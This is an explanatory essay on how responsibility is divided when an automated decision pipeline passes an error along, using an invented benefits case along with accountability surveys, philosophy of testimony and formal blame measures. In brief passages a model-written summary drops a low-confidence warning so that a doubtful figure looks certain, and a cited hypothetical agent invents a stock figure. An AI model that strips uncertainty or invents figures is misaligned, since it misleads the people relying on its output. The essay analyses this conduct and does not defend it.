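# Who is responsible when an automated decision pipeline passes on an error

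## Pipelines, errors and the meanings of responsibility

An automated decision pipeline is a chain of steps that leads to a decision, with each step using the output of earlier ones. Organisations use these pipelines to screen job applications, pay invoices, set prices and decide claims. Each step is an action with an input and an output, carried out by a program, a language model or a person. An agent is a software component, usually built on a language model, that carries out one or more steps. In EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), a survey of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions.

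A handoff is the point at which one step's output becomes another step's input. The later step can usually work only from what it receives there. A language model carrying out a step may write intermediate reasoning, also called chain of thought, before its answer. This text doesn't reach later steps unless the designers pass it on.

Different steps in a pipeline often have different owners. A step's owner is the person or organisation that controls it and can be called on to answer for it. The owner may be the provider, which supplies the AI system, or the deployer, which uses the system on its own account.

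### A misread scan

In an invented case, someone applies for a benefit and sends in a scanned proof of income. The applicant earns 2,400 a month, and the benefits office refuses anyone who earns more than 3,000. The application goes through five steps.

| Step | Input | Action | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The scan | Reads 2,400 as 24,000 and marks the reading as low confidence | 24,000, with the mark |
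| 2 | The file, including the marked figure | Summarises the file and drops the mark | A summary with the bare figure 24,000 |
| 3 | The summary | Applies the rule "refuse above 3,000" | A refusal |
| 4 | The refusal and the summary | Confirms that the refusal fits the summary, without opening the scan | A confirmed refusal |
| 5 | The confirmed refusal | Sends it | A letter to the applicant |

Step 1 is the origin step, where the error first entered the pipeline. Its output was wrong but came with a correct warning. Step 2 passed on the wrong figure and made matters worse by removing the warning, the only sign that anyone should doubt the figure. If a model wrote step 2's summary, it may have mentioned the warning in its intermediate reasoning, but that would not have helped, because step 3 received only the summary.

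Steps 3, 4 and 5 are carriers, meaning later steps that pass on an error they received without adding a new one. Step 3 did what its designers wanted, since a refusal is the right output for an income of 24,000. Step 4 compared the refusal with the summary, and the two agreed. Such a check can catch a misapplied rule but not a false figure in the summary itself. To repair the error, which means to correct a wrong input, step 4 would have had to open the scan, or at least query a benefit application from someone with an income eight times the limit. The opposite of repair is harm, where a step spoils a correct input. For example, a checker would do harm if it changed a true 2,400 to 24,000.

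Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Intelligence may be scalable, but accountability is not’*, gives a commercial version of the same pattern, also hypothetical: one agent invents a stock figure, and the agents after it order far too much. The origin can just as well be a person. Entrepreneur's *Who’s at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* relays the case of a large US retailer where an employee set up an AI system to answer customer emails and made a mistake in its instructions. The system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours. (The story comes from a vice president at a company that sells employee-monitoring software, and he did not name the retailer.)

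Some failures have no single step where the error began. Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that people authorise agents at the level of a task, while permissions apply to single operations and the damage appears only in the outcome. A user might approve 47 operations in a row, each sensible on its own, and end with a result they would never have approved. The fault in such a case may lie in the combination of operations, whereas in the benefit case somebody can compare the scan with the summary and find the mistake.

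### How errors accumulate

Suppose a pipeline has ten steps, and each turns a correct input into a correct output 95% of the time. If errors are independent and no step repairs one, the chance that the final output is correct is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%. For a ten-step pipeline to be right 95% of the time, each step would need to be about 99.5% reliable.

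People often cite this calculation as a reason to distrust long pipelines. The warning is sound, but the calculation makes poor forecasts because both of its assumptions usually fail.

Independence means that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. Real steps share causes of error. Several may use the same model or depend on the same bad scan. If each of the ten steps is still right 95% of the time but the steps are not independent, the share of applications handled correctly at every step can be anywhere between 50% and 95%. It is 95% if all ten steps fail on the same 5% of applications, and 50% if no two steps ever fail on the same application, because the errors then affect ten separate groups of 5%. Shared causes push the figure towards 95%, but they also weaken checking, since a checker that has trouble with the same scans as the reader will miss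 most of the reader's mistakes.

Repair changes the sum more. Let *h* be the chance that a step harms a correct input and *r* the chance that it repairs a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that the run is still correct before a given step, the chance after it is

*p*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *p*)*r*.

With *h* at 5% and *r* at zero, the chance of a correct result after ten steps is about 60%. It rises to about 73% if *r* is 10%, and to about 86% if *r* is 30%. As a pipeline gets longer, this chance approaches zero without repair, but *r*/(*r* + *h*) with repair. These repair rates are made up, and no real pipeline has a single rate for all its steps. In the benefit case, step 3 had almost no chance of repairing anything because its input no longer showed any sign of doubt. Step 4 could have had a very good chance if its designers had given it the scan and set it up to check it.

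Some evidence suggests that organisations stop errors on the way. EY asked about incorrect actions by agents. Among organisations that had seen any, 77% of those that could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the rest. EY notes that this is a correlation, and leaders reported the figures for their own organisations. The figures also leave out errors that nobody had noticed, which would have included the benefits office's error the day after it sent the letter.

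### What "responsible" can mean

Ask who is responsible for the refusal and the answer depends on which of several things the word stands for.

A step is causally responsible for an outcome if the outcome depended on what that step did. If step 1 had read the scan correctly, the applicant would not have received this refusal, so step 1 is causally responsible. But the same test also picks out step 4, which could have opened the scan, and even step 5, which sent the refusal letter. Causation alone therefore does not settle whether the step that made the error or the steps that repeated it should answer for it.

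Some responsibility comes with a role, and people have it before anything goes wrong. In IT Brew's *Who's accountable when there's an AI disaster?* (2025), Nathan Olson of the advisory firm Baker Tilly holds the business team that wanted the system responsible for its outputs and their review, the IT department for safe use and data protection, and the legal and risk teams for compliance. A person can neglect a role without causing damage. A clerk who is supposed to open every scan but never does has failed in that job, even on a day when all the readings are right.

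Blame is a judgement that someone did worse than they should have, given what they knew and could control. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* cites a paper by Madeleine Clare Elish on the tendency to blame whoever was closest to a mistake, even if they had little control over the system. A clerk who carries out step 4 on a screen that shows only the summary is an obvious but poor target for blame. Donna Wilczek of the software company Basware states the opposing principle in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*: "Accountability follows ownership of the process, not proximity to the mistake." On her view, an executive who approves an agent's role answers for that design, while an employee who reviews one case answers only for the decision they could actually make.

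The duty to give an account is the duty to explain what happened, and why, to someone entitled to know. A person can have this duty without being at fault. The head of the benefits office owes the applicant an explanation even if another company built the scan reader and the office chose it carefully. An apology or an admission of guilt would not fulfil this duty if the applicant still could not find out where the 24,000 came from.

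Legal liability is what the law makes someone pay, undo or suffer. It depends on statutes and contracts, and can fall on a party whom nobody blames. It falls on people and organisations. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* reports that in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada accountable for its chatbot's false statement about a discount, and rejected an argument that, in effect, made the chatbot responsible for itself.

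### Why a software step cannot be the last answer

"Step 1 is responsible" makes sense as a causal statement, and an engineer who wants to fix the pipeline needs to know whether it is true. In every other sense of responsibility it is incomplete, because a scan reader holds no office, cannot pay damages and owes the applicant nothing. Somebody chose the scan reader, set the level below which a reading counts as low confidence, and decided what would happen to the low-confidence mark afterwards. Naming the step shows where to look for those people. Kropp, of the consultancy BCG, says in Fortune (2026) that software cannot be hired or fired, so "some human person has to be responsible for that process".

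The alternative way of talking may also make people check an AI's work less carefully. SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) describes an experiment by Emma Wiles of Boston University and her team, who gave 1,261 managers, directors and executives five documents with planted errors and 20 minutes to review as many as they could. They told one group that an unnamed AI tool had produced the documents, another that a human colleague called Alex had, and a third that an AI team member called Alex-3 had. Across the 813 responses that the team counted as reliable, the label made little difference. But managers whose companies already treated AI as an employee monitored the work of Alex-3 16% less intensively than that of the unnamed tool. One manager in the study asked of an agent, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" The monitoring result calls for some caution because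 it appears in one subgroup and hardly at all in the full sample, but it fits Kropp's worry that people hand their own responsibility to the software.

Experts disagree about whether holding AI agents accountable requires new management approaches. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Agentic AI at Scale*, 69% of a panel agreed that it does, mostly because agents act with more autonomy and are harder to understand than earlier software. A quarter objected that treating AI as exceptional distracts from holding people and organisations accountable. Accepting the majority's case for new methods does not require believing that an agent could bear the blame. The harder problem is making ownership effective. Daria Hvizdalova of the automation company Make, also in ITPro, would not run any workflow without a named owner. That owner needs the power to change or suspend the workflow, or else naming them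 only adds another person who was close to the error but could not prevent it.

### Whom managers name

There is little agreement inside companies about who that person is. The evidence comes from *The Adaptive Advantage*, a study by the research firm GBK Collective and Wharton Human-AI Research, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania's business school, published on 13 October 2026. Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026) lists Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe as the study's leaders. The full sample was 1,416 leaders and employees of large US companies, according to Wharton and GBK Collective's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

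The researchers asked who should be responsible if a chatbot makes a significant mistake, as paraphrased in *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh that draws on Bloomberg. About a quarter of respondents each named the employee who uses the AI, that employee's manager, and the company's risk team. Around 10% named the vendor and around 10% were unsure. Press accounts give only these round figures, and they differ on who answered. Entrepreneur describes more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers to founders, while Báo Hà Tĩnh includes ordinary staff among those who disagreed.

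Part of this disagreement may be about what "responsible" means. Respondents who name the employee may mean that the employee caused the error, those who name the risk team may mean that the team should have prevented it, and those who name the vendor may mean that the vendor should pay for it. All three could be right about the same incident. The share of respondents who name each party also seems to depend on which answers the survey offers. Accounting Today reports that in a survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, 28% of respondents blamed the board or executives when an AI system harms the organisation, 20% did not know, and only 2% chose the vendor.

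Still, much of the disagreement probably exists just because no one has made a decision. Korst told Bloomberg that when he asks senior leaders the question, they most often reply that they have never thought about it.

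## Whether the first step to err or the later steps that repeat it should answer

The simplest rule, which we can call the origin rule, holds the owner of the step where an error entered responsible for everything that followed. Managers who have never thought about who answers for an automated error may choose it. In the benefit case, the origin rule makes whoever controls the scan reader responsible for the whole refusal, because step 1 turned 2,400 into 24,000. Under this rule, the owners of the later steps bear no responsibility because they worked from the figure they received.

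The rule is too simple, but there are good reasons for it, and a better rule would have to keep what is right in them.

### Why start with the origin

If the first step had produced a correct figure, every later step could have followed the same procedure, including the careless checking, without causing harm.

But judged by causation alone, step 4 is responsible as well. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) draws on the philosopher Joel Feinberg to distinguish an outcome's many causal factors from the one we cite as "the cause". Choosing that one is a further judgement, which often depends on whether someone departed from what people expect of them. An oil executive may have contributed less to a spill than the rig workers did, but still count as one of its most important causes because he neglected his duty.

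A defender of the origin rule could reply that introducing a falsehood is the kind of departure that justifies citing a step, and often it is. The reply is weak in the benefit case, because anyone who buys a scan reader knows that it will misread some digits. That is why it marks doubtful readings, and it marked this one. The loss of the mark at step 2 was a bigger departure from what the office had reason to expect.

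Another argument for the rule is that responsibility gives people a reason to fix errors, so it should go where a fix does the most good. Suppose the office also uses the income figure to decide on housing support and free school meals. Correcting the figure at step 1 would fix all three decisions, while correcting it at step 4 of the benefit pipeline would leave the other two wrong.

This argument is strong on where to correct a figure but less convincing on where to correct a process. A better scan reader would prevent some misreadings, whereas keeping the marks at step 2 would give some protection to every applicant with a doubtful reading, including those whose scans no reader could make out. The best place for a repair also need not be where the fault lies. The office might find it cheapest to ask applicants to type in their income as well as send a scan, and nobody would conclude from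 this that the applicant was to blame for the refusal.

The remaining argument is that blaming the later steps would be unfair. Dividing up work is pointless if each step has to redo what earlier steps have already done, so a step should be able to rely on what it receives.

### Passing the buck

Philosophers discuss this kind of reliance as testimony, which covers any case where someone believes something because another person said it. *The epistemic significance of address* (McMyler, 2013) argues that the person a speaker addresses may "pass the epistemic buck" by referring anyone who challenges their belief to the speaker, but that someone who merely overheard the remark may not. *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces* (Boyd, 2022) notes that many theories also give the recipient a right to complain to the speaker or otherwise hold them responsible if the claim turns out to be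 false.

Applied to a pipeline, this seems to support the origin rule. Step 5 relied on step 4, step 4 on step 3, and so on. If asked "How do you know that the applicant earns 24,000?", the owner of each step can point to the one before it, except the owner of step 1, who has no earlier step to cite.

On McMyler's view, only an addressee can pass the buck. Step 3 received nothing from step 1, so the question has to go back one handoff at a time, and at each handoff the owner can pass back only what the step received. Step 2 received "24,000, low confidence" and passed on "24,000". If someone asks step 2's owner why the summary gave the figure without reservation, the owner cannot point to step 1, because step 1 included the reservation.

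*Testimony, Trust, and Authority*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of McMyler's book of that name, explains that on his account a listener can pass certain challenges back to the speaker because the speaker has taken on responsibility for meeting them. An insincere speaker has not taken on that responsibility, so it seems to follow that someone who believed a liar has no right to send challenges back to the liar. The reviewer doubts that this is plausible, given how often people lie. A scan reader presents a harder version of the problem, since software cannot take on responsibility at all.

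The rival view, which Schmitt calls evidentialism in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, suits software better. It holds that testimony gives hearers a reason to believe something by giving them evidence for it. Someone who trusts a scan reader is then in much the same position as someone who trusts a bathroom scale. If challenged, they have to explain why they thought the device was accurate, and they cannot refer the challenger to the device itself.

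A defender of buck-passing can answer that a person often vouches for the device. If the provider of the scan reader promised the office that 99% of unmarked readings would be right, the office can refer a challenge about an unmarked reading to the provider. That seems correct, and it explains much ordinary reliance on software. It does not apply to the 24,000 readings marked as doubtful, because the provider declined to vouch for those when it marked them.

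Philosophers also disagree about how much a hearer must contribute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists require the hearer to have positive reasons, not themselves based on testimony, to think the speaker's testimony reliable, and no unanswered sign that the claim is false or unlikely to be true. Anti-reductionists, according to an earlier entry with the same title, hold that testimony is a source of warrant in its own right. Sanford Goldberg argues that even a reductionist can use buck-passing to explain why knowledge from testimony is special. Jennifer Lackey gives both speaker and hearer an essential role. In *Epistemic buck-passing and the interpersonal view of testimony*, Baker and Clark (2017) reply to both on behalf of the anti-reductionists by separating a weaker notion of buck-passing from a stronger one and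 building on the stronger.

If Goldberg is right, a hearer can have the right to pass the buck and still have a duty to have reasons for trusting the source. So the owner of step 4 might have had that duty even if they could pass a challenge back. And probably no version of the right covers a hearer who ignored a plain sign that the claim was wrong.

Perhaps the most important limit is that the buck in this debate is the job of justifying a *belief*, while a refusal is an action. The owner of step 3 may be able to send back the question "Why 24,000?", but not the question "Why do you refuse people based on a figure that nobody has compared with the scan?" The second question is about the office's own design, so the owner of an earlier step can't answer it.

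### What repetition adds

The case against the origin rule so far is that the arguments for it prove less than they seem to. There are also positive reasons to hold later steps responsible.

Someone who asserts a claim takes responsibility for it. The applicant never dealt with the scan reader. The office wrote that the application had failed because of an income of 24,000, and if Boyd's second right means anything, the applicant can complain to the office. Someone who only reports what a source says does not vouch for it, so a colleague who says "the scanner gives 24,000, but that may be wrong" has said nothing false. Step 2's summary could have attributed the figure to the scan reader and kept the doubt, but it presented the income as a fact about the applicant.

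A step with a job other than checking, such as applying a rule, can reasonably be entitled to rely on others. But a checker who relies on what they are supposed to be checking has not done the job. This point applies to a step whose owner has promised a check, when other people have cut back their own checks because of it. It does not require every step to reopen every scan, which would make the pipeline very slow.

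The owners of later steps can also excuse themselves by saying that acting properly would have made no difference. Suppose step 3's program had no way to handle a low-confidence mark and would have refused the application anyway. The owner of step 2 can then say that keeping the mark would have been useless, and the owner of step 3 can say that there was no point in handling marks that never arrived. Each is right that changing their own step alone would not have helped, but if both excuses succeed, nobody is responsible for the missing warning.

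The general form of this excuse is "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have". Thompson points out that an organisation that accepts it from one person may have to accept it from everybody. He adjusts the causal test so that an action still counts as a cause if it would have been necessary for the outcome had no other action been sufficient to produce it. If step 3 had been able to handle marks, the loss of the mark at step 2 would have decided the case, so the loss counts as a cause, and the same reasoning applies to step 3.

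Finally, repetition can make an error look better supported than it is. By the time the letter goes out, the file contains a summary, a refusal and a confirmation, all consistent with an income of 24,000. Suppose that 99% of the reader's unmarked readings are right, but only 60% of its marked ones. The 24,000 was marked, so it has a 40% chance of being wrong, however many times it is copied. Without the mark, it appears to have only a 1% chance of being wrong. If three readers with the same 60% reliability had independently looked at the scan and all reported 24,000, the chance of error would have fallen to about 23%, even if readers who err always arrive at the same wrong figure. Wrong readings would usually vary, which would make the chance much lower. A supervisor who leafs through the file may mistake copies of one reading for independent readings that agree.

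A defender of the origin rule could answer part of this objection by treating the false figure, which entered at step 1, and the false certainty, which entered at step 2, as separate errors. Each owner would then answer for the error that entered at their own step. This improves the rule and deals well with step 2. It does not deal with step 4, which failed to serve its purpose without adding a false figure or removing a warning.

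### How far back the origin goes

The finer version of the rule still assumes that the search for an origin ends at step 1. But the scan reader misread the figure for reasons of its own. The applicant may have sent a faint scan. The provider may have trained the reader on forms with a different layout. Somebody at the office wrote a specification that left out what should happen to doubtful readings, and somebody senior decided to put the pipeline into service. Each of these came before step 1, and each could claim to be the real beginning. (Engineers who look for the responsible step in a failed run use narrower definitions, which stop at the edge of the run.)

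The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant shows how far back a search for the first error can go. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts how operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor because they thought too much water was flowing. They had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. So the first error might be the design of the control room. But valves that should have been open were closed after a test two days earlier, and managers had directed workers to carry out such tests in a way that cut corners. The pipe whose blockage started the trouble had been causing problems for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. An official at the regulator thought valve maintenance was under-regulated across the industry.

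Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, treats this as the problem of many hands, where many people contribute in many ways to a decision and it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. He thinks the usual responses, which rely on hierarchical or collective responsibility, distort the idea of moral responsibility. He prefers to judge people individually, by what they caused and whether they acted in ignorance or under compulsion.

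Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. Elish reports that she listed many hands as one of four barriers to accountability, along with bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without being liable for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* places her among writers who treat answerability as crucial, while others look mainly at who must pay. Someone who applies the origin rule carelessly can run into several of her barriers at once. Saying "The scan reader made a mistake" blames a computer, treats the mistake as unavoidable, and leaves out the many people who decided what to do about it.

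Thompson's later work suggests two ways to keep the search under control. One is to describe the outcome more precisely. A dozen people may be partly responsible for the refusal, but perhaps only one of them decided that summaries need not carry the marks. The other is to reject negligent ignorance as an excuse. An executive can be responsible without having foreseen the particular mistake, if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. The head of the benefits office could not have predicted that this applicant's 2,400 would gain a digit, but should have known that scan readers add and lose digits.

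Even so, Thompson accepts that blaming individuals has limits. After a large disaster, the faults of everyone involved may add up to less than the harm. The people who designed the organisation may have left, and those who knew about a defect may have had no power to fix it. He therefore wants organisations to appoint specific people to monitor their design and change it when necessary, so that it is clear who is to blame next time. These overseers need both independence and inside knowledge, but he admits the two are hard to combine because insiders learn most from colleagues who are also their friends.

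The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 deliberately chose not to blame individuals. Thompson objects that an account without individual responsibility is a poor guide for later decision makers. A benefits office that announced only that "the process has been improved", without saying who was responsible, would likewise give its next head little guidance.

### The nearest person

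People who look for someone to blame rarely trace a chain of events back to its start. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the newspapers looked no further than the control room operators. Less than two weeks later, a Los Angeles Times headline attributed the accident primarily to "human error". Elish calls the position of those operators a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over what it did, and so protects the system's reputation.

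Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot could no longer work and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have pushed it down. At the most extreme angle, the computer rejected the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. American news reports focused on the pilots' loss of control. A CNN report mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

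Elish accepts that these people made mistakes. She says that the operators' actions led to the accident at Three Mile Island and made it worse, and that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover. Her complaint is that their responsibility is out of proportion to their control. American aviation rules still make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, even though software now does most of the flying.

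Operators are not always blamed when an automated system fails. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. Its display indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks the slow discovery of the harm helped the technicians avoid blame, because months of inquiry had already placed the fault with the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. The technicians also had no way of detecting the malfunction, apart from patients' reports of pain. Elish supports her account with a few famous accidents that she chose because they illustrate it. They show how operators come to be blamed unfairly, but they cannot be used to estimate how often this happens.

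An article in AIhub adds that the people who absorb the blame also regularly correct errors unnoticed, and the AI gets the credit. The clerk at step 4 may have caught dozens of misread incomes this year, but people will notice the clerk only for the one that got past. That does not excuse a clerk who had the scan and did not look at it. But being first or last in the pipeline is not enough reason to blame a step.

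### Hiding behind a step

Some people benefit from a badly aimed search. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, give the name agency laundering to a way of avoiding responsibility by letting a process stand in front of it. On their definition, someone launders their agency if all of the following are true:

1. They are morally responsible for some area of decisions.
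2. They make sure that something else, whether a process, a person or an organisation, has a causal part in those decisions.
3. They present it, openly or by implication, as neutral, reliable or the like.
4. In doing so, they obscure how much they themselves caused.
5. As a result, they fail to account properly for what happens in their area.

In their first example, which involves no computer, a head of department wants to abolish a subject, fills a committee with people who agree, and then tells the subject's angry supporters that the committee decided. In a variant, the head knows that any committee would vote the same way, but appoints one out of a sincere belief in shared government. The first four conditions may still hold, but the fifth does not, because setting up the committee is now the only thing the head has to explain.

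Houston's school district used a statistical system called EVAAS, which scores teachers by their pupils' test results, to decide which teachers to dismiss. The district defended the system as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, which is different from a teacher's contribution to that progress. The American Statistical Association pointed out in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a marginal effect on such scores. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district gave the dismissed teachers a faulty explanation for their dismissal. They contrast this with the sentencing of a man named Loomis in Wisconsin, where the judge consulted a program that predicts reoffending but also gave independent reasons for the sentence. The state's supreme court insisted on such reasons, which left the judge responsible for the decision.

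One objection is that laundering is only a metaphor. Rubel and colleagues reply that money laundering is also a metaphor, and that the concept distinguishes cases that look alike. For example, Uber's app reminds drivers how close they are to their earnings goal, and the company is open about why. The app also draws drivers to places where it predicts higher fares. If enough drivers come, the higher fares disappear, and Uber has said that the market sets the price. Both practices keep drivers on the road, but Uber attributes its own actions to the market only in the second.

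A more serious objection comes from Andreas Matthias, who argued in 2004 that some learning machines are so unpredictable that nobody has enough control over them to be responsible for what they do. If he is right, a manager who blames such a machine is not hiding anyone's responsibility. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether these responsibility gaps exist, but they also consider the people who tested the product, or didn't, and put it into use, and their reasons for doing so. They add that announcing a responsibility gap can itself be a way to launder agency.

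The origin rule can serve the same purpose. If the head of the benefits office tells the applicant that "the scanner misread your document", the statement is true but draws attention away from the decision to let summaries drop the marks. Pointing at step 4 diverts attention just as well. Rubel and colleagues observe that a human in the loop can be a means of laundering as much as a machine can. The head may not intend to mislead anyone. The definition Rubel and colleagues give seems to allow for inadvertent laundering, although they leave its moral importance open.

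### Judging a later step

Position in the chain, then, settles very little. The facts that matter are about what each step had in front of it, what it was for, and what it did to the claim. They can be put as questions:

- **Did it have access to the source?** Without the scan, nobody can compare the figure with it. The operators at Three Mile Island relied on the wrong tank because they had no direct reading from the right one.
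- **Did it have a duty to check?** An entitlement to rely on earlier steps cannot cover a step whose purpose is to examine them.
- **Did it have the means to check?** People are responsible only so far as they could have done otherwise, and that takes time, skill and the power to stop a case as well as access.
- **Was there a warning sign?** A sign that a claim is false weakens any right to rely on it, and someone who neglects the sign cannot plead ignorance.
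- **Did it change the claim or its apparent certainty?** If it did, it added something that the owner cannot pass back to an earlier step.

The last question can settle a case alone. A step that makes a doubtful claim look certain has introduced an error, and its owner is responsible for that even if the step had no duty to check anything. The other questions have to be considered together. Nobody could have fulfilled a duty to check without the access or means to do so, so responsibility moves to whoever set up the step. If there was no standing duty to check, a clear warning sign can create a duty, though perhaps only to pass the warning on or to ask.

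| | Step 2 (summary) | Step 3 (rule) | Step 4 (confirmation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | Had the marked figure | No, only the summary | Depends on whether the screen offers the scan |
| Duty to check | No, but a duty to summarise accurately | No | Yes |
| Means to check | Needed only to copy the mark | None | Depends on time, access and the power to stop a case |
| Warning sign | Yes, the mark | Only the size of the figure | Only the size of the figure |
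| Change to the claim | Removed the doubt | None to the income figure | Made it look checked |

Step 2's owner clearly shares responsibility. The owner had no duty to verify incomes at that step, but keeping the mark required no verification. If a language model wrote the summary, it matters whether the office told it to keep such marks and whether the summary form had a place for them. If both were true and the model still dropped the mark, the office has to explain why nobody had tested for this.

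Step 3 is the least to blame, because it applied the right rule to a figure that no longer had any warning attached. Whoever wrote the rule can fairly be criticized for not adding a second threshold, so that a person would look at cases with figures this large. But the fault is minor, because some people with high incomes do apply for benefits by mistake, and the office had already assigned the checking to step 4.

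Whether the clerk at step 4 shares responsibility for the refusal depends on what "human review" involved. If the clerk could open the scan with one click, had a few minutes for each case, and could send a doubtful one back, then the clerk had both the duty and the means to check a figure that was odd enough to deserve a look. In that case the clerk shares responsibility even though the error entered three steps earlier, but these facts don't settle how large that share is.

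Suppose the screen shows only the summary, and the clerk has a few seconds for each of several hundred cases. Hvizdalova of Make, again in ITPro, suggests that if people approve 99% of what an AI proposes, the approval is probably a rubber stamp. A high rate could also mean that the proposals are very good, so planting a few known errors would help to show whether anyone is catching them. This clerk might still have queried the 24,000 if there was any way to do so, but could not have discovered the true income. Most of the responsibility for the missing check belongs to the manager who designed the step and called it a check, because the word "confirmed" on the file gave everyone else a reason to stop looking.

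## Dividing responsibility when several steps could have stopped the error

In the benefit case, the provider of the scan reader, the owner of step 2 and the clerk at step 4 may all have contributed to the refusal. Computer scientists and economists have proposed several ways to quantify each contribution. The results differ because the methods measure different things, such as how much the outcome depended on a step, or how much of the bill its owner should pay.

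Failures with several causes are common enough to need methods for dividing responsibility. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) covers 95 failed runs of systems built from language-model agents. In 26 of them, a second, unrelated fault contributed to the failure. The median error passed through five recorded hops before it became visible, so later steps often had several chances to catch it.

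### How much depended on one step

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, begin with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one of the six majority voters could have changed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, no voter could have changed it alone, although the votes together decided it. They give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to be different before the outcome depended on that cause. Anything that is not a cause scores 0. In the 6–5 election, *k* is zero, so each majority voter scores 1. In the 11–0 election, five others would have to switch sides first, so each voter scores 1/6.

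Suppose step 3 would have paused a marked case. Then the refusal happened only because step 1 misread the scan, step 2 dropped the mark, and step 4 did not open the scan. Reversing any one of these failures would have prevented the refusal, so each of the three steps scores 1. In a simple chain, every step that could have prevented the harm on its own scores 1. Ten such steps would total 10, so the scores are not shares of responsibility.

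Suppose that the office uses two programs to extract the income, and refuses the application if either reports more than 3,000. Both misread the scan. Correcting one program's error would not change the outcome, because the other's would still trigger the refusal. But if one program had been right, the refusal would have depended on the other. So *k* is 1, and each program scores 1/2.

The same reasoning applies to the excuses that step 2 dropped the mark and that step 3 could not have handled it anyway. Each failure would change the outcome only after one change elsewhere, so each scores 1/2. Both steps therefore bear some responsibility, but less than a step whose failure would have decided the outcome by itself.

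The responsibility score depends on the causal model. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her throw scores 1/2 in a model that records only who threw. It can score 1 in a model that also records whose rock hit, depending on which imaginary situations the model allows. An engineer who describes a pipeline in more detail may therefore change the scores without discovering anything new about the failure.

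People's judgements of cause also depend on what is normal or typical, and Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, reviews a refined definition that takes this into account. That definition would single out step 2, because its failure was less expected than the misreading. People also feel that responsibility shrinks as more people share it. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the only voter in a 1–0 election and a winning voter in a 100–99 election both score 1, but Chockler and Halpern admit that the second may feel less responsible. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

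### What the owner could know

A step can be critical even if its owner had no reason to expect a problem. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. It is the average of the owner's degree of responsibility in each situation they thought possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each situation was.

They illustrate the difference between responsibility and blame with a firing squad of ten marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks all ten are equally likely to have the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

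Suppose the clerk at step 4 can always spot a misreading by opening the scan, and every misreading leads to a wrong decision unless the clerk stops it. If the office told the clerk that 1 reading in 50 is wrong, the clerk's degree of blame for skipping the check is 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0, or 0.02. If the office said 1 in 5, the degree of blame is 0.2. The clerk's responsibility for this refusal is 1 in both cases.

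A manager who knew the rate was 1 in 5 but told the clerk 1 in 50 would therefore deserve a higher score than the clerk for the same missed check. Besides the average error rate, the clerk also knew that this reading was eight times the limit. If half of all such readings are wrong, and the clerk knew or should have known that, the clerk's score for ignoring this one is 0.5. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor's degree of blame is zero if judged by what the doctor knew, but high if judged by what a lawyer can argue the doctor should have known.

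A low degree of blame for one case can also hide a bad policy. A clerk who never opens scans has a degree of blame of only 0.02 for each application at the lower error rate. But if errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision in 100 applications is about 87%. Whoever sets the clerk's workload is deciding about all 100 applications, so that person should be judged by the higher number.

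### Shares that add up to one

Neither of these scores shows how to divide a loss. If the office and the provider each have a degree of responsibility of 1 for a loss of 400, they still have to decide how much each of them pays.

The Shapley value is the usual tool for dividing responsibility among several faults. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) traces it to economics, where it was meant to divide fairly a surplus that several producers had earned together. To apply it to a failure, an analyst considers adding the faults one at a time, in every possible order, and notes which addition makes the harm happen in each order. A fault's share of responsibility is the proportion of orders in which adding it makes the harm happen.

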